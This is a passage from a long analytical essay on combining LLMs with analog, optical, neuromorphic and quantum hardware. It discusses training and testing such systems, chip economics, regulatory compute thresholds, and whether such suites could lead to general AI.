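| Hill climbing (repeated small improvements) | 1.65 |
| ArchAgent | 1.93 |

Random choice achieved more than half of ArchAgent's gain, so the available parts account for much of the benefit. Newer GPUs also contributed, although Emani and Manjusha write that they restricted the main comparison to one generation of hardware. ArchAgent beat hill climbing by 17%, based on one run of each. In two shorter runs ArchAgent averaged 1.71, and with a weaker LLM it scored only 0.87, worse than the H100 system it was meant to improve.

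These scores come from formulas, not from real hardware or a detailed simulator. The formulas ignore congestion in network switches, for example, so they could favour designs that move a lot of data between different chips. Emani and Manjusha plan to test the best designs in simulators next. Until then, the evidence that ArchAgent's designs would work as well as predicted is weaker than the evidence that an LLM can search a large catalogue efficiently.

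### What remains for engineers

The shortage of kernel programmers is becoming a much smaller obstacle for digital chips. An agent can now write most of the common operations in hours if the chip has a working compiler, useful error messages and thorough tests. Engineers still have to build all three, and LLM-written kernels can be correct but slow on an unfamiliar platform.

Agents that write kernels depend on quick, reliable feedback, which is harder to get from unusual devices. A digital kernel's output should match a reference within a small rounding error. An analog chip's output changes with noise and drift, so engineers must first decide how much error the whole model can tolerate. Conventional computers can check small quantum programs by simulating them, but not the large ones that would justify a quantum computer.

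Even perfect code may not be enough. The Braille network scored 48.6% on Loihi 2 because the chip updates its neurons differently from the simulator, and a better translator can't always remove such a difference. Someone may have to retrain the network for the chip or choose a different network. An LLM agent could help with that too, but this is machine-learning research, and testing the results takes far longer than testing a kernel.

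## Training, testing and paying for mixed systems

Mixed systems face three problems that better compilers don't solve. Retraining a network to suit an unusual chip is difficult because the usual training method requires knowing how the chip's output responds to small changes in its input. The system's behavior can also drift after training. Finally, chip makers have to sell enough chips to recover the cost of designing them.

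### How training assigns blame

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. For each weight, it multiplies the slopes of all the steps between the weight and the error. A step's slope is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly.

Suppose a tiny suite consists of one digital weight, w, and one analog chip. The weight turns an input of 1 into w, the chip squares that number, and the answer should be 3. If the chip's output is y, the error is (y − 3)², and the slope of the error with respect to w is

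2(y − 3) × (slope of the chip)

A perfect squaring chip has a slope of 2w. At w = 1 the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so training raises w. If the chip's slope is unknown, the software can't compute this product. It can still train the weights after the chip, but it has no gradient for those before it.

One remedy is to train with a digital model of the chip, but the model has to be very accurate. Suppose the model computes w² while the real chip returns 1.2w². If the target output is 3, training in simulation settles on w = 1.73, and the real chip then returns 3.6. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) estimates that training one analog learning circuit this way would require a model accurate to about 0.1%.

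*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) proposes physics-aware training, which takes the output from the real device and uses the model only for the slope. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.05, the real output goes from 1.2 to 2.2 and then to 2.97, and training stops when it reaches 3, at w = 1.58. The model's slope is wrong throughout, but it only has to point in roughly the right direction.

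They tested the method on a device that passes laser pulses through a crystal in five successive layers, with about 250 physical settings and 10 digital ones. It learned to recognise seven spoken vowels with 93% accuracy. Training in simulation reached at most about 40%, because the simulation's errors, though small, grew from layer to layer. In a test on handwritten digits, adding optical layers to a simple digital network raised its accuracy from about 90% to 97%. A larger digital network could do as well, so this doesn't show a new ability.

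At the scale of an LLM, physics-aware training would save little, because the backward pass stays digital. That pass normally takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so by Amdahl's law, training would be only 1.5 times as fast even if the forward pass took no time. The device would also have to process all the training data. At one word per microsecond, a single device would take 116 days to process ten trillion words. Several devices could share the work, but only if they behaved alike or the training allowed for their differences.

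### Learning from repeated trials

Software can also estimate a slope by trial and error, without a model of the chip. In the example, it would run the real chip with w at 1.1 and at 0.9. The errors would be 2.40 and 4.11, which gives a slope of −8.6, almost exactly right.

Nobody can test billions of weights one at a time, so evolution strategies change them all at once. The software makes N copies of the model, adds small random changes εᵢ to the weights of each copy, and gives each copy a score Rᵢ. It then changes the original weights by

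α × (1/N) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ

where α sets the size of the step. This moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The copies only have to run forwards, which saves memory. According to Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B needs about 600 GB of memory to train with a standard optimiser and about 60 GB with trials.

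The estimates are noisy because each score reflects billions of changes at once. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods for unconventional hardware, puts the training time of the basic trial methods at roughly that of backpropagation multiplied by the number of parameters. That would rule them out for an LLM.

Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computation than this suggests, probably because it requires only modest changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 copies per step to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a puzzle where the solver must make a target number from a few given ones, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best of the usual reinforcement-learning methods. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution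 Strategies at the Hyperscale*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs in 12 hours, raising its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

Training a model from scratch is much more expensive. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model using more than a million copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same depth and width that they trained by backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. If that ratio held, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost $18 billion. The transformer also used a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which LLM developers normally choose. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) reports that backpropagation with AdamW converges on a budget at which trials alone stall early. *EA4LLM* (2025), however, reports steady improvement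 in models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both findings may be right, since a model can improve steadily and still end up far behind one trained by backpropagation.

A suite in which an LLM calls a tool is easier to train. Reinforcement learning makes the LLM more likely to repeat calls that led to good results, and it needs gradients only for the LLM's probabilities, not for the tool. But it needs many calls. If a device takes an hour per call, a hundred thousand calls made one at a time would take more than 11 years.

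### Training the parts separately

Engineers can measure the chip on its own instead of sending errors through it. In the example, they would find that its output is 20% too high and multiply it by 0.83. The weight from the simulation, 1.73, would then give the right answer.

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, suggest a similar approach for analog hardware with permanently fixed weights. Small digital networks before or after the hardware would learn to correct its errors. If every copy of the chip behaved the same way, one set of corrections would work for all; otherwise, each copy might need its own training. They also imagine thousands of such devices under a digital "manager" that learns which device suits which job. Only the manager would need training, so the cost would depend mainly on its size and the number of trials. This is still a research proposal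 supported by rough calculations.

For LLMs, the nearest existing method keeps the pretrained weights fixed on analog arrays and trains small adapters. Analog devices can store only a limited number of levels, so they may lose small updates. If neighbouring levels are 0.01 apart, an update of 0.001 rounds to zero. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* therefore proposes accumulating small updates and writing them to the device once their total is large enough to store. Training adapters costs much less than retraining the whole model, but it requires an LLM already trained on digital chips.

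Local learning gives each block of a network its own goal, so no error signal has to pass between blocks. Momeni and colleagues report that dividing one network into three blocks cut its GPU memory use by a factor of 2.8. Such methods have matched backpropagation on tasks with up to 100 possible answers, whereas LLaMA-3 chooses each token from about 128,000 options. Momeni and colleagues consider it far from clear that local learning can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

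A compromise called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random matrices. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) used an optical processor to multiply by these matrices and trained networks with more than a billion parameters, including transformers. The method usually loses some accuracy, and it still requires the slopes of the network's nonlinear steps.

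Some circuits can measure slopes themselves, as in equilibrium propagation. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes measuring them from the difference between two connected copies of a circuit. Its example of generating the training signal inside the hardware has only 15 parameters, so the method is still far from training an LLM.

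Training can't correct every hardware flaw. Noise-aware training can handle moderate random errors, but *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) finds that the structure of a distortion matters more than its size. Training can compensate for a severe distortion if the gradients stay stable, but it fails when strongly linked nonlinear errors make them erratic, so engineers have to recalibrate or redesign the circuit.

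### Testing a suite that changes

A digital model's test results remain valid as long as its weights and software stay the same, but an analog chip's accuracy can drop within a day. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* reports that, one day after programming, unmodified LLMs fall to near random guessing in most of the settings tested. Its correction method recovers 28 percentage points of accuracy on average. With the better converters, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models come within 4 points of their original accuracy, but smaller models remain further below theirs. Test results for an analog chip therefore need a date and a record of the chip's last calibration, and different copies of the chip may need separate tests.

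Rare faults matter more when a task has many steps. If a device gives a bad answer once in a thousand calls, an agent that calls it 200 times has an 18% chance of receiving at least one. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 calls without a fault. If each call takes an hour, the test takes 125 days, and the device may drift in that time.

When a suite gives a wrong answer, testers can misidentify the cause if they replace one part at a time with a part known to be good, because training may have adjusted the other parts to compensate for a faulty one. In the earlier example, physics-aware training set w to 1.58 to suit a chip whose output was 20% too high. Replacing that chip with a perfect one would change the answer from 3 to 2.5, so the perfect chip would appear faulty. Testers need to record what passes between the parts and compare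 it with what each part should have produced from its actual input. This is easy for a solver's text output, but often impossible for light inside a crystal.

Testing the language model alone isn't enough, because a new harness can greatly raise a model's score, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, and a new tool could similarly increase a dangerous ability. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five parts with three versions each make 243 possible suites, not counting cases where one part fails and another takes over. A developer could test the combinations it sells, but users can connect an LLM to tools the developer has never seen.

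### Legal thresholds and unusual hardware

The same problem affects laws that use training compute as a sign of a model's abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers in a standard digital format. A regulator could count the multiplications in an analog array as equivalent operations, but a circuit that solves an equation by settling into a stable state has no obvious number of operations. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analog computers don't execute a sequence of instructions. Running time is also a poor measure of their work, as explained earlier.

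Quantum processors make the choice of unit even more important. Simulating a single operation on all the amplitudes of 98 qubits, the size of Quantinuum's Helios, would take more than 10²⁹ conventional steps. Counted in those steps, one operation is more than 10,000 times the threshold, but counted in quantum operations, any existing machine would fall far below it. The threshold also doesn't account for abilities that come from tools added after training. These problems matter little while developers train the leading LLMs on digital chips, and the European Commission can designate models on other grounds. But a law for mixed systems would probably have to rely more on tests of what they can do.

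Some supporters of modular AI argue that if general AI emerges from a fast-changing mix of specialised parts, controlling access to compute will delay it only briefly, and governments should focus more on access to training data. This is a conjecture, and it is weakest for suites that depend on a leading LLM, because training one still takes a huge cluster of GPUs. It would be more convincing if small, widely available parts could do most of what that LLM does.

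### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for the argument, mentioned earlier, that the available hardware helps determine which research ideas succeed. A lack of suitable hardware once held back neural networks. Researchers knew about backpropagation in the 1980s, but large networks became widely used only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues showed how well GPUs could train them. Today a new analog or spiking chip has few programs to run, so few customers buy it, and few researchers then design networks for it. Hooker's argument explains how a good idea can fail, but investors can't use it to identify which failed ideas were good.

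A new chip also competes with the GPUs on sale when it launches. Suppose it offers five times as much computing per dollar as today's GPUs but takes three years to reach the market. If GPUs improve by a factor of 1.5 per year, it will offer only about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as they do at launch, and a year later it will have no advantage. AI models change too, and the *Future of Compute Series*, a commentary by the venture-capital firm Octopus Ventures, which invests in chip technology, warns that chips designed for today's models may be irrelevant by the time they go on sale. Momeni and colleagues expect that analog and other physical networks will need to be thousands or even millions of times more energy-efficient than digital electronics to succeed commercially, while Q.ANT's target for its optical circuit is 30 times.

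Sales volume matters because design and software cost the same however many chips a company sells. If these fixed costs are F, each chip costs v to make, and the company sells n of them, the cost per chip is

v + F/n

With an invented fixed cost F of $200 million and an added cost v of $5,000 per chip, the average cost of a chip is $25,000 if the company sells 10,000 and $5,200 if it sells a million. If a GPU that does the same work costs $15,000, the company has to sell 20,000 chips to match that price.

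LLMs may make these volumes easier to reach. *Physical Foundation Models* argues that hard-wired chips make more sense now that a few large models serve huge numbers of users, and that manufacturers could release a new chip about once a year. Taalas's HC1 chip, which has Llama 3.1 8B wired in, reportedly runs that model about ten times faster than GPUs and uses about a tenth of the power. But each chip would have to pay for itself before customers wanted the next model, and hard-wiring the weights doesn't reduce the memory needed for the KV cache.

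Investors have taken such risks. In September 2025, PsiQuantum raised $1 billion to build optical quantum computers. Three months later, Unconventional AI, a start-up working on analog and brain-inspired computing, raised $475 million. Public money supports earlier-stage research. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £42 million for Scaling Compute, a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. None of its teams appears to have published a saving of that size on a complete LLM.

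Groq has had the clearest commercial result so far. Octopus Ventures listed the company, which had raised about $350 million, among those struggling to break Nvidia's hold on data centres. Nvidia later made a deal for Groq's technology that Tom's Hardware puts at $20 billion, and the LPX went into full production in 2026. Groq's chip is digital and does the same arithmetic as a GPU, so its success is little guide to the prospects of optical or quantum computing. But it suggests that a new chip may reach the market sooner if it works alongside GPUs than if it replaces them.

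## Does a suite lead to general AI? The argument premise by premise

A mixed system can sell well without bringing general AI any closer. The claim that suites lead to general AI rests on four premises:

1. LLMs on present hardware will not become general AI, or not at a bearable cost.
2. Other computing technologies can supply what LLMs lack.
3. Engineers can join these technologies to an LLM at a net gain.
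4. The joined system would be general, and not just a collection of specialists.

If the last three premises are true, a suite could become general AI. Only the first premise, that LLMs fall short, makes a suite necessary, because if it is false, a larger LLM might get there first. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four about a 24% chance. The 70% is invented, but the example shows that an argument can be more likely wrong than right even when every step sounds plausible.

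### Do language models stop short?

The case against LLMs looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. According to AEI's summary, RAND's researchers said that LLMs are confident when they are wrong, memorise instead of reasoning, and make mistakes when someone rewords a simple problem. They also warned that good training text is finite. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relied partly on leading models' poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy.

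ARC-AGI-2 scores rose so much in 2026 that they no longer support this argument. GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and OpenAI published proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so rote memory is no longer a good explanation of what LLMs do.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* attributes much recent progress to training on tasks with clear right answers, such as code and proofs, where a program can check each attempt and reward the model. Few jobs are like that. A head teacher who has to calm an angry parent gets no score afterwards, and the article reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

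LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss three limits that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, sees in LLMs:

- An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token. This works for text because the list of tokens is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a picture of 10 × 10 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ versions.
- A pure LLM has no model of how an action changes the world, so it can't plan by searching for the actions that lead to a goal.
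- Developers can't train a model on every question, so an unusual one may get a nonsensical answer.

LeCun accepts that some systems search by having an LLM generate many candidates and a second network pick the best, but he no longer calls these pure LLMs. This makes his claim about planning easier to defend but less important, because developers can add search wherever it helps. The claim about unusual questions has held up less well, since Astra did fairly well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, even without a harness made for them.

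Critics also disagree about what should come next. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Only Marcus's view directly suggests a suite. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. It's hard to justify much more confidence in either direction.

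### Dettmers on the limits of hardware

Even if LLMs could become general, the cost might be too high. Tim Dettmers knows the hardware well and is known for methods that let large models run on small machines. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues this point from the physics of computing, in three main steps.

The argument starts from the efficiency of moving data, which improves more slowly than the efficiency of arithmetic. A designer could fit far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory could supply with data.

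Next, Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Numbers have already shrunk from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and they can be halved only twice more before each is a single bit. Dettmers expects that any further change will trade one advantage for another.

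The last premise is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step in ability needs ten times as much computation as the one before. If chips also become ten times better per dollar between steps, every step costs the same, say $1 billion. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers therefore predicted that scaling would last one more year, or perhaps two.

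Dan Fu, who leads the kernel team at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his main points: large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, answering questions often uses less than 10%, and the models of the day were built on older hardware. The two then debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026).

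Using the idle chip capacity in Fu's figures would delay the limit but not remove it. Perfect use of the chips would make training at most five times as efficient, which is less than one tenfold step. The low figure for answering questions is also a misleading measure of waste, because decode usually has to wait for memory. Better software can't eliminate all that idle time, though chips with faster memory, such as the LPU, can eliminate some of it.

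Better algorithms may offer more room. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) found that the amount of computation used in deep learning was growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, so large savings might be possible. Warnings about limits on computing growth have also come too early before. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser wrote in *AI and Compute* that the growth in training compute could not continue for long, but developers went on to train much larger models.

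Other forecasts partly support Dettmers but put the limit later. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* expects GPUs made with the current type of transistor to stop improving between 2027 and 2035. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, at the best available price, the number of transistors per area stopped growing more than a decade ago, though it was still growing for buyers willing to pay any price. *The case for AGI by 2030* describes similar limits, with spending on computation and research unable to keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, but concludes that either general AI arrives soon or progress probably slows.

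So far, events have gone against Dettmers. He called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, and the results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 described above came the next year. But some of those gains came from better training and harnesses, and his two years don't end until December 2027. His title also claims more than the cost argument supports, because he counts physical work as part of general AI. His view that much of robotics is either already solved or not worth paying for has little bearing on a definition based on cognitive work.

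A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay objected that he ignored analog memory devices, which might be far more efficient than GPUs. This objection supports the case for suites, because computing inside memory addresses the problem Dettmers starts from, and another technology becomes more attractive if GPUs have stalled. By his own reasoning, though, analog memory would be one more improvement that manufacturers can make only once. He was also pessimistic about alternatives in silicon in an older comment, written as a PhD student under the name tim_dettmers. He argued that a chip as dense as the brain would overheat, and that even stacking a few extra layers of memory produced so many faulty chips that it was barely worth doing.

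### What is missing, and would a new chip supply it?

Suppose LLMs fall short of general AI. If a GPU could provide a missing ability, given the right program and enough time, then researchers need a new algorithm for that ability. New hardware would only run the algorithm more efficiently.

Learning on the job is the gap that critics mention most. *The AI Race* argues that general AI must remember the problems it has met and the solutions it has tried, so it doesn't repeat its mistakes. A harness can already keep such a record in ordinary files. Updating the model's weights is harder because of catastrophic forgetting, which is a problem on any chip.

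Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, thinks that fixed weights also prevent an LLM from having truly new ideas. He wants to combine the LLM with a constantly changing graph of concepts, a form of neurosymbolic AI. In an early demonstration, his company's system designed a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, light and flexible, with layered scales like a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they aren't engineers. Researchers had been publishing on such structures for decades. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the combination can do something an LLM alone can't.

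People also learn from much less experience. One learner needed 50 supervised hours to learn to drive, according to the Transformer article, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. (This understates the learner's experience, which included years of watching how objects and people move.) A chip that used the same learning method as Waymo's system would need just as many miles.

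Understanding the physical world also looks like a problem of algorithms and data. JEPA, LeCun's alternative to LLMs, compresses visual input into a summary and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects. JEPA is a different neural network, but it can run on GPUs, so it doesn't need a different kind of computer. Such world models are still at an early stage, and the data they need is so scarce that start-ups pay people to record themselves cooking and doing laundry while wearing cameras on their foreheads.

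An LLM may not need a separate world model. *Transformer* describes a small GPT that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, transformers gave almost perfect driving directions for New York, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. So a model can learn some of the structure of its world from text, but it can also give good answers without learning that structure.

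Robots are the main exception. SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think* points out that an AI company can train the LLM it wants and then find hardware to run it, while a robot's designer has to start with the hardware the robot can carry and build a model that fits. Better chips would directly improve the model inside the robot. They would help less with its training, because physical events, such as a cup falling, take just as long however fast the processor is. *When Bits Hit Atoms* makes the general point that computation and search can grow quickly but interaction with the physical world can't.

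Reliability mostly calls for software, such as solvers and proof checkers. Energy is the only gap on the list that new hardware is an obvious way to close, but saving energy matters to this argument only if Dettmers is right that cost will stop LLMs, or if the system has to run on a battery.

Supporters of new hardware can cite the hardware lottery in reply, but they should then be able to name the algorithm that GPUs have held back, or at least show a small version of it that does something new.

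### Which pairings have shown a gain

The clearest gains in ability come from combining LLMs with conventional software. Pairing CPUs with GPUs increases speed and, according to the manufacturer's figures, so does pairing GPUs with chips that have fast on-chip memory. No one appears to have shown that adding analog, optical, neuromorphic or quantum hardware to a capable LLM works better than spending the same budget on the LLM alone.

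Gains from pairing technologies don't necessarily add up in a larger suite. With six parts there are 15 possible connections, each with its own format, delays and errors. Sending everything through the LLM cuts the number to five, but the LLM then has to translate every request and result. If it keeps the meaning intact 98% of the time, a task with 20 hand-overs has a 67% chance of finishing without a mistake. Checks between steps can raise this figure, at least where a program can recognise a bad result. A designer would therefore do better to add parts one at a time and keep only those that help, which probably leads to a small suite.

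### Would the whole be general?

A system might pass all these tests and still be a collection of specialised tools. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the best-known argument that such a collection can be general. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI as a growing range of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones to handle requests that no existing service could. Together, the services could cover any task, even though no single one would be general.

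Maykish and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they imagine an AI that coordinates more than 700 specialised models, has better memory and planning, and is therefore "much more general". Drexler's version is stronger because it includes a way to handle unforeseen tasks.

A task that no part of the suite was built for shows how this might work. Suppose a bridge closes for a year and a small ferry company needs a new timetable, which two village councils that distrust each other must both approve. The company has a suite with an LLM, a constraint solver, a traffic simulator and a fast optical chip. The solver can produce a timetable, and the simulator can estimate the queues. But one council keeps complaining about engine noise, and its letters suggest that its real grievance is a car park the other village built ten years ago. Someone has to notice this and find an offer that both councils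 can accept.

If the suite succeeds, the LLM will have handled the unplanned part, because no other component can read the letters and guess the reasons behind them. Drexler's system could instead try to develop a service for negotiating with councils. To train and test that service, it would need many examples and a way to tell good offers from bad ones, but the company has only a dozen letters and one chance. A development service that could manage with so little would already be close to general AI.

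Drexler can reply that development also breaks down into limited jobs, such as collecting data, choosing a method, training and testing. Companies and hospitals divide work in a similar way, and their employees together do things that none of them could do alone. But each employee is also a general intelligence who can notice problems outside their own job, which a specialised service may not do. Drexler's approach is therefore most convincing for work that recurs often. A collection of services might match people on a long list of such tasks and still do badly in whole jobs, where unusual problems turn up every week.

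LeCun would question the standard, because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. He points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. On this view, it would be unfair to reject a suite because its parts are specialists. That is a good reason to judge the system by what it can do, including on unfamiliar tasks, rather than by how it works inside.

This can be tested by having outsiders write 100 new tasks after engineers have finished the suite. Suppose the whole suite solves 60, the LLM alone solves 55 on the same budget, and the other parts without the LLM solve 2. The suite would be better than the LLM, but nearly all of its generality would come from the LLM. If the LLM alone solved only 20, the combination would account for much more of the suite's generality. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a suite with unusual hardware.

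### Two challenges to what people infer

Even someone who accepts all four premises might draw the wrong conclusion from them. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly outperformed systems into which researchers built their own knowledge. If a suite's designers decide that one part plans, another remembers and a third reasons, they build in their own theory of how thinking works, and a larger model that learns its own division of labour may overtake the suite.

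The lesson counts most against suites in which people have fixed which part does what. Sutton named both search and learning as methods that benefit from more computation, so including a solver is consistent with his advice. AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with tree search, also fits the lesson well. It taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. Cheaper chips fit the lesson even better, because they provide more of the computation that Sutton recommends relying on.

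Scott Alexander challenges a different inference. Many people reason that if LLMs can't become general, then general AI must be far away. Alexander replies with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long something will last when all one knows is how long it has lasted already. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough of some size, the chance of another within the next s years is roughly

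s / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of something as important within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For a breakthrough as important as modern deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander also expects laboratories to adopt a new method quickly, because they already have the computers. Scaling would then continue from where LLMs stopped.

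The rule is crude. By Alexander's own dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. In 2009, the rule would have given only about a 2% chance of a breakthrough the following year. It also gives no reason to think that the next breakthrough will be the one general AI needs. Still, Alexander is right that general AI could arrive soon even if LLMs don't lead to it.

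Alexander's argument raises two problems for supporters of suites. If LLMs stall, the replacement could be another neural network on the same GPUs, so their failure wouldn't by itself be evidence for combining technologies. And a suite that depends on new hardware couldn't use the shortcut he describes. A laboratory could load a new kind of network onto its existing machines within weeks, but if the method needed analog arrays or qubits, someone would first have to manufacture them in huge numbers and write their software. The more a suite depends on unusual hardware, the better the old inference holds, and the longer it would take to reach general AI by that route.

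### Reaching general AI, or reaching it sooner

The strong conclusion is that general AI will come from a suite because other technologies supply abilities that LLMs lack. The modest one is that suites speed up progress along a route that still relies mainly on LLMs. The modest conclusion requires only that joining the parts brings a net gain and that progress depends at least partly on the cost of computing or on the tools an LLM can use. It doesn't require LLMs to fall short or a collection of specialists to be general.

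If a suite made computing five times cheaper while the cost of AI workloads kept falling fourfold each year anyway, a given workload would become affordable about 14 months sooner. If only hardware improvements were lowering the cost, which would then fall more slowly, the suite would save four years. But if the main obstacle to general AI is a missing idea, cheaper computing helps only by letting researchers try more ideas.

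An LLM with a code interpreter already counts as a suite, and AI companies are unlikely to take such tools away from their best models, so the first general AI will probably be a suite in that sense. This doesn't support the case for optical, neuromorphic or quantum hardware. The strong case for those would require a broad set of cognitive tasks that a suite with such hardware can solve and an LLM with ordinary software can't, even on a much larger budget.
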